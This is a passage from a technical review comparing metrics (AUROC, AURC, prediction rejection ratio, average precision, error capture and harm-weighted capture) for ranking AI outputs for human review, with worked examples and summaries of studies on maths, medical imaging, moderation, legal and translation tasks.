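Ding and colleagues also wanted a measure that shows the cost of review. Each low-confidence output may need a person or a larger model to handle it, so coverage largely determines the operating cost. Unlike an ROC curve, a risk-coverage curve shows coverage on one axis, but reducing the curve to an area removes this advantage.

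### When every measure agrees

Ding and colleagues proved that when two models have the same accuracy, one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if the same is true of its risk-coverage curve. This holds even if the two models' confidence scores come from different methods.

The proof compares the models at the same coverage, where both have released the same number of answers. If one has a lower selective risk, it has released fewer errors and therefore more correct answers. This means it has held back more of the errors and fewer of the correct answers, which puts it at a better point on the ROC plot.

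When one model's curve dominates in this way, that model is at least as good on AUROC, AURC, AUGRC and error capture at every budget, so there is no need to decide which measure to trust. When the curves cross, as they do for B and C, the theorem doesn't determine which model is better. Plotting the curves is a sensible first step because the areas alone don't show whether they cross.

The theorem doesn't extend to models with different accuracy, as Ding and colleagues' altered classifiers show.

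### Estimating AURC from a sample

An evaluator has only a sample of outputs, so the true percentile of each error is unknown. The usual AURC calculation replaces the weight −ln(1 − G) with a sum based on the error's rank. If r is its position counting up from the least confident answer, the weight is

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

Zhou and colleagues justified this weight by showing that it equals the average of −ln(1 − G) over the percentiles that an answer of that rank could have. They also studied a simpler version, −ln(1 − r/(N + 1)), which is always slightly lower. For the most confident of 1,000 answers, the two weights are 7.49 and 6.91.

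If the top-ranked answer is wrong, that error alone adds 0.0075 to AURC, while all 100 errors together add only about 0.005 under a perfect ordering. With score C, a single error at the top would account for about a quarter of AURC.

Both estimates are somewhat biased but approach the true AURC as the sample size N grows. Zhou and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / N), slightly slower than the usual 1/√N. Most of the uncertainty comes from the most confident answers. With 1,000 answers, their formula gives a typical error of about 0.03 in the weight of the middle-ranked answer and about 1.3 in the weight of the most confident one. The error for the most confident answer hardly changes with a larger sample, but that answer makes up a smaller part of the whole.

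They tested the estimates on photographs and Amazon reviews by splitting large test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 outputs and comparing each batch with the full set. Both versions became more accurate as the batches grew. Franc and colleagues had proposed a simpler lower bound on AURC because it is easy to optimise, but it stayed well below the true value and didn't always improve with more data.

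### The prediction rejection ratio

Researchers who study language models often use another summary of the same curve, the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a toolkit for comparing uncertainty methods, plots the average quality of the remaining outputs as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. The ratio compares the area under that curve with the areas for random and perfect orderings:

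PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

A perfect ordering gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a score that tends to reject good outputs first gets a negative number. When outputs are simply right or wrong, the average quality of the remaining outputs is 1 minus the selective risk, so

PRR = (e − AURC) / (e − AURC of a perfect order).

Score B has a PRR of 0.56 and score C has 0.75. For a single model, PRR always ranks scores in the same order as AURC, and it weights confident errors as heavily as AURC does.

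Some papers may use a different curve under the same name. *LM-Polygraph* cites *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) for its use of PRR, but Traub and colleagues describe the error-retention curves in that work as equivalent to generalised risk. With generalised risk, the ratio simplifies to 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.56 for B and 0.67 for C. PRRs are therefore hard to compare across papers unless each paper states which curve it used.

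PRR works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations and summaries, whereas AUROC would need a cutoff between good and bad. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses PRR for this reason. PRR also depends less on the model's accuracy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studies how step-by-step reasoning affects the confidence of models that read images, uses PRR as its main measure so that a change in accuracy won't look like a change in ranking. The paper adds AUGRC as a second measure to reflect performance in use.

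### Areas over plausible budgets

An evaluator can also leave out the part of the curve where the rejection rate is too high to be practical. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* calculates PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%, because rejecting more than half of the outputs is usually impractical. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) does the same for complete runs by AI agents. *ReDAct* (2026), also about agents, uses the same limit so that excessive rejection doesn't inflate the quality of what remains.

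A limit of 50% is still much higher than many review budgets. In the running example, the choice of limit determines which score looks better.

| Part of the curve used | PRR of B | PRR of C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 10% rejected | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Up to 30% rejected | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Up to 50% rejected | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Whole curve | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With a 50% limit, C still scores better, which would mislead a team with time for 100 reviews. The limit has to be close to the number of reviews the team can do.

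*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses much tighter limits, 10% for one set of recordings and 30% for another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. These limits restrict the measurement to the range where a perfect ordering would still place errors. But they depend on the model's error rate, which may have little to do with how many people are available to check its output.

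Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some of the curve is irrelevant. The equivalent measure for capture is the average share of errors caught across review budgets up to a chosen maximum. For budgets up to 20%, the average is 46% for B and 30% for C.

A maximum budget also limits the influence of confident errors. In both AUGRC and AURC, an error's weight stops growing once its confidence percentile passes the maximum, because it goes unreviewed at every budget under consideration. For AURC with a maximum of 20%, an error at the 99th percentile has about twice the weight of one at the 10th percentile, compared with 44 times over the full curve.

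In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) train models with a capped weight of this kind. They argue that AURC gives "extremely large weights to high-confidence examples" even though the order among those examples usually means little. They want to improve calibration, not review, but their argument applies equally to evaluation.

Papers need to state the range of coverage over which they calculated the area. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about spotting wrong answers from how a model's uncertainty changes as it reasons. The original paper reported the same AURC, 0.311, for two signals, a yes-or-no flag and a count of violations. Both signals rank the same 221 of 300 answers first, so their areas would be identical if the calculation stopped at 73.7% coverage. Over the full curve, the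 areas would generally differ because the count also orders the other 79 answers.

But the original paper's figure for a perfect ordering, 0.068, doesn't fit that explanation. With 63% of answers correct, a perfect ordering would have an area of about 0.01 up to 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 over the full curve. The reproduction therefore calculated the area over both ranges. The signal beat all the simple alternatives over both ranges in one combination of model and dataset, and in another it did so only up to 73.7% coverage. The original claim that it always beats them didn't hold over either range.

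A partial area still gives every budget in its range equal weight. A team that knows how its staffing varies can instead average the share of errors caught at the budgets it expects, weighted by how often each occurs. If it has time for 100 reviews on half its days and 300 on the other half, B would catch about 64% of the errors on average and C 60%.

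## Which metrics have predicted error capture in experiments?

The formulas show that a metric can disagree with error capture, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with real confidence scores. The studies reported here do not settle that question. The score with the higher AUROC caught more errors in five of six comparisons in one study and in five of nine in another. In a third study, the Brier score and ECE both ranked the best system first on one set of comments and last on another.

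### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would cover many models and tasks, with several confidence scores for each model's answers. Researchers would mark every answer right or wrong and split the answers at random into two samples. They would use the first sample to calculate ECE, the Brier score, AUROC, AURC, and error capture at the planned budget, and the second to calculate only error capture. For every pair of scores on the same answers, they could then check whether the score that did better on a given metric in the first sample had higher error capture in the second.

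The test needs a second sample because metrics calculated on the same answers share the same sampling noise. If a few errors happen to get low confidence scores in one sample, AUROC and capture both rise, which makes them look more closely related than they are. Comparing scores on the same answers also keeps the error rate fixed.

When errors are few, a steadier metric such as AUROC could predict error capture better than error capture on the first sample does, even though it measures something slightly different. In a sample with 20 errors, capture changes by 5 percentage points when one error crosses the cutoff. AUROC depends on the position of every error, so it barely changes when one error moves a few places.

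For serious errors, people would also have to mark which errors are serious, and the samples would have to be much larger. If one error in 20 is serious, a sample with 100 errors contains about five serious ones. None of the studies reported here runs this test, either for serious errors or for errors in general. Those that measure capture do so on the same answers as the other metrics.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil et al., 2023) compared 523 ready-made image classifiers on AUROC, ECE, AURC and the coverage possible at a required accuracy. One classifier could release 80% of images at 95% accuracy, while another couldn't reach 95% at any coverage. However, coverage at a required accuracy fixes the error rate and lets the number of reviews vary.

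### AUROC and average precision at a 5% budget

Gulati and Wunder provide the best evidence on small budgets. They compared their probe with the model's own judgment for three open models, each tested on the grade-school maths problems and on MATH. With a 5% budget, the probe caught more errors in all six settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.

The table shows how far the probe was ahead on each measure. The last column follows from the capture figures and error rates.

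| Model and questions | AUROC | Average precision | Error capture (points) | Extra errors per 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B, grade-school | +0.030 | +0.203 | +22.5 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school | −0.015 | +0.120 | +9.3 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school | +0.116 | +0.233 | +10.7 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | +0.092 | +0.237 | +5.5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | +0.040 | +0.081 | +1.3 | 7 |
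| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | +0.169 | +0.194 | +2.1 | 21 |

The probe had a higher AUROC than the model's own judgment in five settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 on grade-school problems, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.048 to +0.017, so the test did not establish a difference. When 5% of answers were reviewed in that setting, the probe found 43 of the 107 errors and the model's own judgment found 33. At a 20% review budget, this advantage had almost disappeared. The probe was better only at choosing which answers to review first, and AUROC gives those answers no more weight than the rest.

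The size of an AUROC gain was also a poor guide to the improvement in error capture. Llama's AUROC gain on MATH was the largest, but it raised capture by only 2.1 points because there were far more errors than reviews. Counting the extra errors caught per 100 reviews accounts for this limit. Even on that measure, Gemma's small AUROC gain on the grade-school problems led to a larger improvement than Llama's much larger gain on MATH.

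Average precision did better. To calculate it, an evaluator goes down the review queue, records at each error the share of outputs so far that are wrong, and averages those shares. A common method treats outputs with the same score as one step. In the running example, score B puts 60% of the errors in its first group, where precision is 60%, and the other 40% in its second, after which precision is 10%. Its average precision is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40. Score C gets 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28.

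Average precision ranks B above C, which is correct for 100 reviews, while AUROC, AURC and AUGRC all rank C above B. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, average precision was higher for the probe in all six settings, including the one where AUROC showed no difference, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The rank correlation with extra errors caught per 100 reviews is 0.66 for average precision and 0.43 for AUROC, but six settings are too few to show that this gap is real. Average precision also summarises the whole queue, so it would still rank B above C for a team with 300 reviews, when C catches more errors.

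Gulati and Wunder reported no calibration metrics, so their study can't be used to test whether ECE or the Brier score predicts error capture. They trained the probe on a sample with extra copies of the rarer class, which shifts its scores, so they treat the scores as a ranking rather than as probabilities.

### AUROC and AURC at a 20% budget

AUROC was less reliable in an October 2026 study of medical images, even though the budget was larger. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline retinal blood vessels, skin lesions, and colon polyps. These models label every pixel, so an error is a mislabeled pixel and a 20% budget means reviewing a fifth of the pixels.

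One study compared two scores in nine combinations of dataset and network. The first score, from test-time augmentation, measures how much the model's predictions vary across transformed copies of an image, such as flipped ones. The second measures how close the model's probability is to one half, so it needs no extra model runs. In four of the nine combinations, the score with the better AUROC caught fewer errors at the 20% review budget.

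Five correct out of nine is about what chance would produce, but the sizes of the differences were more informative. When test-time augmentation had a bigger lead on AUROC, it tended to have a bigger lead on capture (Spearman rank correlation 0.70). Augmentation came out ahead in seven of the nine combinations, but its average lead was small, so a slight change could reverse the result. A large AUROC lead is probably better evidence of higher capture than a small one.

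Nine combinations are too few to establish how strong this relationship is. Even if they were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and they aren't fully independent because four of them use the same polyp images.

The study also allows a limited test of AURC. Maganti and Gowda trained a second model to predict which pixels were wrong and compared its score with raw uncertainty in 18 settings. The trained score caught more errors at the 20% budget in 16 settings, while raw uncertainty had the better AURC in three. The two measures gave opposite rankings for skin lesions with one network. The trained score caught 93.6% of the errors, compared with 93.2% for raw uncertainty, but its AURC was worse (0.0052 versus 0.0045). A few extra errors among the most confident pixels would be enough to produce the worse AURC.

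### The Brier score in comment moderation

Kivlichan and colleagues argued in 2021 that the Brier score is a poor measure of how well a model and its moderators work together. Their benchmark had ten systems, one for each combination of five ways of estimating uncertainty and two ways of training. They trained each system on Wikipedia discussions and tested it on other Wikipedia discussions and on comments from news sites.

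The table shows how the best system in each of four comparisons ranked on each metric. "Combined AUROC" is the AUROC-based measure of the model and moderators together, described earlier. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. SNGP modifies a network to improve its uncertainty estimates, and an SNGP ensemble averages the predictions of ten SNGP networks. Focal loss is a training loss that gives easy examples less weight. For average precision, the table uses the area under the precision-recall curve, a close equivalent.

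| Comparison | Best system | Brier score | ECE | Average precision | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Combined AUROC, Wikipedia, 10 systems | SNGP ensemble, focal loss | 1st | 1st | 8th | 4th |
| Combined AUROC, news sites, 10 systems | Deep ensemble, focal loss | 10th | 10th | 9th | 6th |
| Error capture, news sites, 5 systems with standard loss | SNGP ensemble | 4th | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
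| Error capture, news sites, 5 systems with focal loss | SNGP ensemble | 2nd | 1st | 1st | Joint 1st |

The first two rows support the claim about the Brier score, which was lowest for the best system on Wikipedia and highest for the best system on the news sites. But they are equally strong evidence against ECE, and average precision did badly in both cases. Combined AUROC depends heavily on how well the model detects toxic comments before review. The model's own AUROC for detecting toxicity was highest for the best system both times, although it doesn't measure how well the model finds its own errors. These rows are therefore weak evidence about confidence scores.

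The last two rows report direct tests of error capture, and every metric comes fairly close to predicting it. ECE ranks the best system as high as AUROC does. However, the systems within each group differed little on most of these metrics. On the Wikipedia comments, all the systems also captured errors about equally well, so there were almost no differences to predict.

Kivlichan and colleagues cited the SNGP ensemble with standard loss as support for their claim, because it had the best review precision at small budgets on Wikipedia but the worst Brier score of its group. However, its Brier score was 0.0549 and three of the other four systems scored between 0.0544 and 0.0548, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. Average precision ranked all five systems in the same order as review precision. With focal loss, the SNGP ensemble again had the best review precision, but this time it had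 the best Brier score and only the third-best average precision.

Moderators could start with the comments whose predictions were most uncertain or with those predicted to be most toxic. On Wikipedia, starting with the uncertain comments improved combined AUROC more than any change of model did. On the news sites, it caught more errors than starting with the most toxic comments only up to a review budget of about 2%. Calibration metrics such as Brier score and ECE could not have shown which order would work better, because they are calculated from the model's probabilities, which are the same for both.

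### Training for better calibration

Some training methods improve calibration but make it harder to find errors. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods on image classifiers and found that most made AUROC and AURC worse. They explain that the methods lower confidence on all images, including those the model gets right, which removes information about which images are hard.

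Their results also include a measure close to error capture at a fixed budget, and it doesn't always agree with AUROC. It is the share of errors released without review when the threshold releases 95% of the correct predictions, so the share caught is 100% minus this figure. With ordinary training, this threshold sends about 8% of the images to review. The table shows results for one network, ResNet110, on CIFAR-10.

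| Training | ECE | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 9.9 | 55.0% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 15.1 | 58.8% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 10.7 | 54.2% |
| Flat minima | 0.50% | 0.938 | 5.6 | 60.5% |

For all four networks tested on CIFAR-10, mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, made AUROC and AURC much worse but increased error capture at this threshold by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. Each figure averages three training runs, and the gains are about as large as the variation between runs, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than their size. On CIFAR-100, capture rose for two networks and fell for two. On the much larger ImageNet, mixup, focal loss and a third method, label smoothing, all reduced capture slightly, in agreement with AUROC.

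Calibration and ranking can improve together. Training for flat minima, which looks for a network whose predictions hardly change when its weights change slightly, improved every measure in the table. Zhu and colleagues wrote that a proper strategy might benefit both calibration and ranking, and in their experiments training for flat minima usually did.

The largest recent comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), reports a trade-off between calibration and ranking, but its averages indicate the opposite. The study collected 347,496 worked answers from six open models. It trained confidence methods on ten datasets and tested them on six others, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. A model that read the whole written answer had the best AUROC (0.672), and a version that also took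 account of the reasoning steps had the best ECE (0.148).

The method with the lowest ECE had an AUROC of 0.670, which was 0.002 below the highest. That gap amounts to a difference of at most 0.2 percentage points in error capture, averaged over all review budgets. Across the ten methods in the main results, those with a lower ECE tended to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. One reason is that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned every method for a mixture of the two metrics. When they tuned for AUROC alone in early trials, calibration was often very poor.

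Their main results don't include error capture at a fixed review budget, but the answers and correctness labels are public, so other researchers could calculate it without rerunning the models. Those researchers would first need to check a sample of the grades for open-ended answers, because a language model assigned them.

Maganti and Gowda call calibration "an even weaker proxy" than AUROC for review decisions, because ECE was not positively correlated with AUROC in their nine combinations. This is weak evidence, partly because they compared ECE with AUROC and not with error capture. Also, lower ECE means better calibration, so if better calibration went with better ranking, ECE and AUROC would be negatively correlated, which is compatible with their result. The intensive-care study described earlier was inconclusive too.

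### Comparisons at different budgets

A system can catch more errors just by sending more cases to review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, studied predictions of whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read each case and gave an overall probability and a score for each paragraph of facts. Saka then tested whether fusion, which combines the paragraph scores mathematically, improved the results. A simple baseline scored the paragraphs by word frequency instead. Cases without a clear prediction went to a human.

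The first five rows below come from 200 cases, half of them violations, and their error rates among released cases are derived from Saka's other figures. The last two rows come from the full set of 1,000 cases, with paragraph scores from the word-frequency baseline.

| System | Sent to review | Errors caught | Released cases that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus alone | 49% | 69% | 14% |
| Opus with fusion | 79% | 87% | 22% |
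| GPT-5.5 alone | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with fusion | 78% | 87% | 20% |
| Word frequency with fusion | 41% | 62% | 16% |
| Untuned system, 1,000 cases | 71% | 72% | 14% |
| Tuned system, 1,000 cases | 86% | 96% | 3% |

With fusion, the language models in Saka's study caught 87% of their errors instead of about 68%, but they also sent 79% of cases to review, far more than without fusion. Reviewing 79% of cases at random would catch 79% of the errors. Saka concludes from the higher capture rate that fusion made the models safer, but the cases that went out without review were wrong more often with fusion than without it.

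The usual metrics correctly indicated a problem here. With fusion, ECE for Opus rose from 0.158 to 0.457, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.830 to 0.816. For GPT-5.5, AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.783. AUROC here measures how well a system ranks violations above other cases, not how well it detects its own errors. The comparison with the review-queue results isn't exact, because the ECE figures include one fusion method that Saka dropped before testing the queue.

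The tuned system's result is more persuasive. The untuned system caught 72% of its errors by sending 71% of the cases to review, and choosing the same number of cases at random would have caught about 71%. The predictions it released without review were also less accurate than always guessing "violation", which would have been right in 90% of the cases. After tuning, the system caught 96% of its errors by sending 86% of the cases to review. About 3.7% of the errors escaped. The abstract says 0.5% of errors did, but by the paper's definition that figure is a share of all cases.

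Saka also found that two systems with AUROCs of about 0.83 differed greatly in how many cases they could release at 95% accuracy. The word-frequency system with fusion could release 42%, while Opus alone could release almost none. The 42% is probably too high because Saka adjusted the probabilities on the same cases used for this test.

### Changes after the test

A metric can predict capture well on one set of answers and still mislead a team when the questions change. Gulati and Wunder tested this by training the probe on one of two sets of maths questions and using it on the other. The table gives each score's AUROC on the new questions. The last column is for a simple detector, also trained on the other set, that uses seven surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of digits.

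| Model and new questions | Model's own judgment | Probe trained on same questions | Probe trained on other questions | Surface features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, grade-school | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5, grade-school | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| Llama, grade-school | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.692 |
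| Llama, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.771 |

The transferred probe was worse than the probe trained on the same questions in all six cases, and worse than the model's own judgment in five. For Llama on MATH, it was much worse than the seven surface features. Gulati and Wunder also tested a version of the probe with the influence of those features removed. In the same transfer, its AUROC fell to 0.448, so a team using it would on average catch fewer errors than with random review.

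For MATH, the models not only faced a different type of question but also ran at lower numerical precision and could write longer answers, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop in performance. The transfer results are in AUROC, so they don't show how much error capture fell at a 5% budget. Even so, a team that chose the probe for its test results and then changed all three conditions would probably have done better with the model's own judgment.

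Maganti and Gowda found a similar problem with their trained scores. They transferred a score from one dataset or network to another in 18 pairs and measured AURC. The transferred score was significantly better than raw uncertainty in eight pairs and significantly worse in seven. A new score trained on the target data was better in nine pairs and worse in four.

The unit that people review can matter as much as the data. Reviewers don't check scattered pixels, so Maganti and Gowda repeated part of their analysis with larger units such as blocks, patches and connected regions. With the same predictions, the preferred method changed in 62.9% of the tested combinations of unit and budget. With one network on the polyp images, the same uncertainty method caught 46% of the errors when the units were fixed blocks and 80% when they were the most uncertain patches.

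The 62.9% comes from a single dataset with 20 test images of the retina, so it isn't an estimate of how often reversals happen elsewhere. On the same images, changing which errors counted, for example by counting only missed vessels, reversed the preferred method in 57.1% of the settings. Allowing for reviewers who make mistakes reversed it in 16%. None of these tests involved real reviewers.

The result can even depend on who marks the errors. Two people outlined the vessels in those retinal images, and they disagreed about 5.3% of the pixels, mostly at the edges of vessels. Test-time augmentation had an AUROC 0.019 higher than another method when the first person's outlines were treated as correct, but the difference was 0.001 and not significant when the second person's were used. Every score performed close to chance on the disputed pixels.

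Capture can also overstate the benefit when the reviewer can't correct the flagged answers. Gulati and Wunder sent the least confident 10% of answers to grade-school questions back to the model, which made five new attempts and took a majority vote. Choosing those answers with the probe instead of the model's own judgment raised Llama's accuracy by 1.22 percentage points but made no difference to Gemma's, although the probe had caught far more of Gemma's errors at 5% review. Retrying all 1,319 questions would have corrected only 19 of Gemma's answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, so finding more errors could hardly help.

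## How should serious errors be counted?

Error capture gives every error equal weight, so a team can catch most of a system's errors and still miss most of the serious ones. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong answers in the running example are serious, and only 3 of those 10 have score B's lower value, 0.55. A team that reviews the 100 answers scored 0.55 finds 60 errors but only 3 serious ones, so error capture is 60% while capture of serious errors is 30%.

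With 100 reviews, score C catches half as many errors as B, but it may catch slightly more of the serious ones. If all 10 serious errors are in C's low tier of 300 answers, reviewing 100 random answers from that tier will find 3.3 of them on average.

Capture of serious errors is the number of serious errors among the reviewed outputs, K_S, divided by the number in the whole sample, W_S:

C_S(b) = K_S / W_S.

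Harm-weighted capture gives each error a harm h and divides the harm of the reviewed errors by the harm of all errors:

C_h(b) = Σ h over reviewed errors / Σ h over all errors.

If every error has the same harm, this is ordinary error capture. If serious errors have a harm of 1 and all other errors have a harm of 0, it is capture of serious errors. The table shows how the result for 100 reviews changes between these two extremes.

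| Harm of a serious error, if others do 1 | Score B | Score C |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 51% | 31% |
| 50 | 35% | 33% |
| Only serious errors count | 30% | 33% |

B is the better choice until a serious error does about 91 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

Harm-weighted capture suits losses that add up, such as refunds, where ten errors of $100 cost as much as one of $1,000. However, one enormous error can decide the result. Capture of serious errors suits cases where no number of small mistakes is as bad as one large one, or where people can't agree on the weights. But it treats an error just over the threshold for "serious" the same as a catastrophe. Serious errors are usually few, so it helps to report the count, such as "3 of 10", next to the percentage.

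Counting serious errors also requires a threshold for severity. *ELICITED* (2026), a study of emergency-department triage, uses the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The study classes an error as severe when a model assigns 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as 1 or 2. Claude Fable 5 rated patients as less urgent than recorded in 41% of cases, compared with 34% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 made fewer errors of two or more levels than several open models, so the ranking of models depends on how large an error must be to count.

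In the same study, most of the models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe errors. These are averages, so they don't show how many severe errors reviewers would catch with a given budget, but a queue based on the other models' confidence would probably be poor at catching them.

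### Ranking by expected harm

When some errors would do more harm than others, a team should first review the answers with the highest expected harm, which is the chance of an error times the harm it would do.

This ranking needs calibrated probabilities, because changing the probabilities can reorder the products even if the probabilities stay in the same order. Suppose an error about a medicine dose does five times as much harm as any other error. The table compares an ordinary answer whose score B is 0.55 with a dose answer whose score B is 0.65.

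| Answer | Harm | Chance of error, original B | Expected harm | Chance of error, recalibrated B | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, marked 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dose, marked 0.65 | 5 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 0.044 | 0.22 |

Recalibration moves the ordinary answer ahead of the dose answer in the review order. The recalibrated values also have to be right for dose questions in particular. If 15% of the dose answers marked 0.65 are wrong, each has an expected harm of 0.75 and should be reviewed first.

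Severity needs a numerical scale for the same reason. If a dose error does 20 times as much harm instead of 5 times, the expected harm in the last column rises from 0.22 to 0.89, and the order changes again. Multiplying every severity by the same number does not change the order, but any other change might. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors in AI-drafted visit notes from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. These ratings work well for setting a cutoff, such as 4 or above, but they are riskier as multipliers because an error rated 4 may be far more than twice as harmful as one rated 2.

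Park and colleagues multiply risk by severity and ease of repair in their second review queue. They state similar conditions and don't claim that their numbers meet them.

A team that cares only about serious errors can avoid the multiplication by ranking answers on a single estimate, the chance that each one is seriously wrong. Only the order of the estimates then matters. Training such an estimator takes many examples of serious errors, which may be hard to collect.

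Ranking by estimated harm can also do worse than ranking by confidence, even when harm is the measure. *CRS-Triage* (2026) compared ways of deciding which triage predictions to accept, using a penalty that depends on whether the predicted urgency is too high or too low. With 80% of cases accepted, selecting those with the lowest estimated penalty gave an actual penalty of 0.239. Selecting by a confidence score that combined the model's uncertainty with the reliability and consistency of the patient data gave 0.208, and let through slightly fewer cases with urgency set too low (4.7% compared with 5.1%). The confidence score used extra information about the data, so this isn't a clean test of weighting by harm, but it does show that a rough estimate of harm can be less useful than a better estimate of which predictions are wrong.

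### Major errors in translation

Some scores already take severity into account. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded a sample of the translations from 0 to 100, seeing only the Pali and the English. Review went from the lowest average grade to the highest.

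Metzger used two sets of labels to identify wrong translations. The same three models labelled 3,000 translations by majority vote, this time with a published human translation for reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of these using the same reference. A major error materially changed the meaning, for example by leaving out essential content or reversing who did what to whom. A minor error was worth correcting but didn't mislead the reader about the main point.

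| Labels | Share reviewed | Major errors caught | Most possible | All errors caught | Most possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Author, 500 translations | 10% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| Author, 500 translations | 20% | 73.6% | 100% | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Models, 3,000 translations | 10% | 81.6% | 100% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Models, 3,000 translations | 20% | 94.7% | 100% | 71.9% | 100% |

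Reviewing the riskiest 10% caught 43 of the 91 errors the author labeled major but only 5 of the 99 labeled minor. In the running example, by contrast, serious errors are harder to catch than ordinary ones. The difference is probably that a confidence score is supposed to reflect only the chance of an error, while a quality grade can also fall further when the error is worse. By the models' labels, the average grade was 95 for valid translations, 87 for those with minor errors and 69 for those with major errors.

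The share of major errors caught fell from 81.6% with model labels to 47.3% with human labels, but most of that drop may be due to the smaller number of reviews relative to errors. Metzger attributes it to the change from model labels to human judgment. Metzger deliberately filled the smaller, human-labeled sample with difficult and high-risk cases, so it had 91 major errors for 50 reviews. The ranking caught 43 of them, when the most it could have caught was 50. The larger sample had 207 major errors for 300 reviews, enough to catch them all, and the ranking caught 169. As a share of the most it could have caught, the method did slightly better on the human labels (86% compared with 82%).

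AUROC for separating major errors from everything else isn't subject to this limit, but it also fell, from 0.970 to 0.924. One possible reason is that the same three models provided both the grades and the labels, so a translation with an error that all three missed would be labelled valid and given a high grade. The models' standards also differed from the author's. Of the 117 translations that the models labelled as major errors in the smaller sample, the author agreed on 85, called 26 minor and considered 6 valid.

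Shared blind spots are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Metzger also tested grades from a weaker panel of DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok and Kimi models, none of which had supplied labels. Its AUROC fell even further, from 0.885 to 0.789. The sample included 80 translations chosen because the two panels disagreed about them, which may have lowered the weaker panel's AUROC more. Testing each panel against both sets of labels on the same 500 translations would show the effect of the labels more clearly.

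*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with severity labels from models. It compared quality scores from people and models for 64 items containing different kinds of error. People scored items with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than those with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Newer models may judge severity better, and Metzger's panel did identify 85 of the author's 91 major errors. But a team that lets a model decide which errors are serious should check a sample of those decisions, because they determine what the queue appears to catch.

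### Confident errors

In a study of questions about company filings, Wang defined confident errors as wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight new attempts. This definition doesn't take harm into account, so a confident error may be trivial. Wang is concerned that such errors give users no reason to doubt the answer and also pass through automated filters.

The table shows what each way of ranking answers caught with a 20% review budget. The combined score comes from a classifier trained on the model's token probabilities and its judgment of its answer. The early probe reads the model's activations just before the model starts to answer, and the other probe reads them during the answer.

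| Model | Errors counted | Own judgment | Combined score | Early probe | Probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B | all | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | confident | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | confident | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
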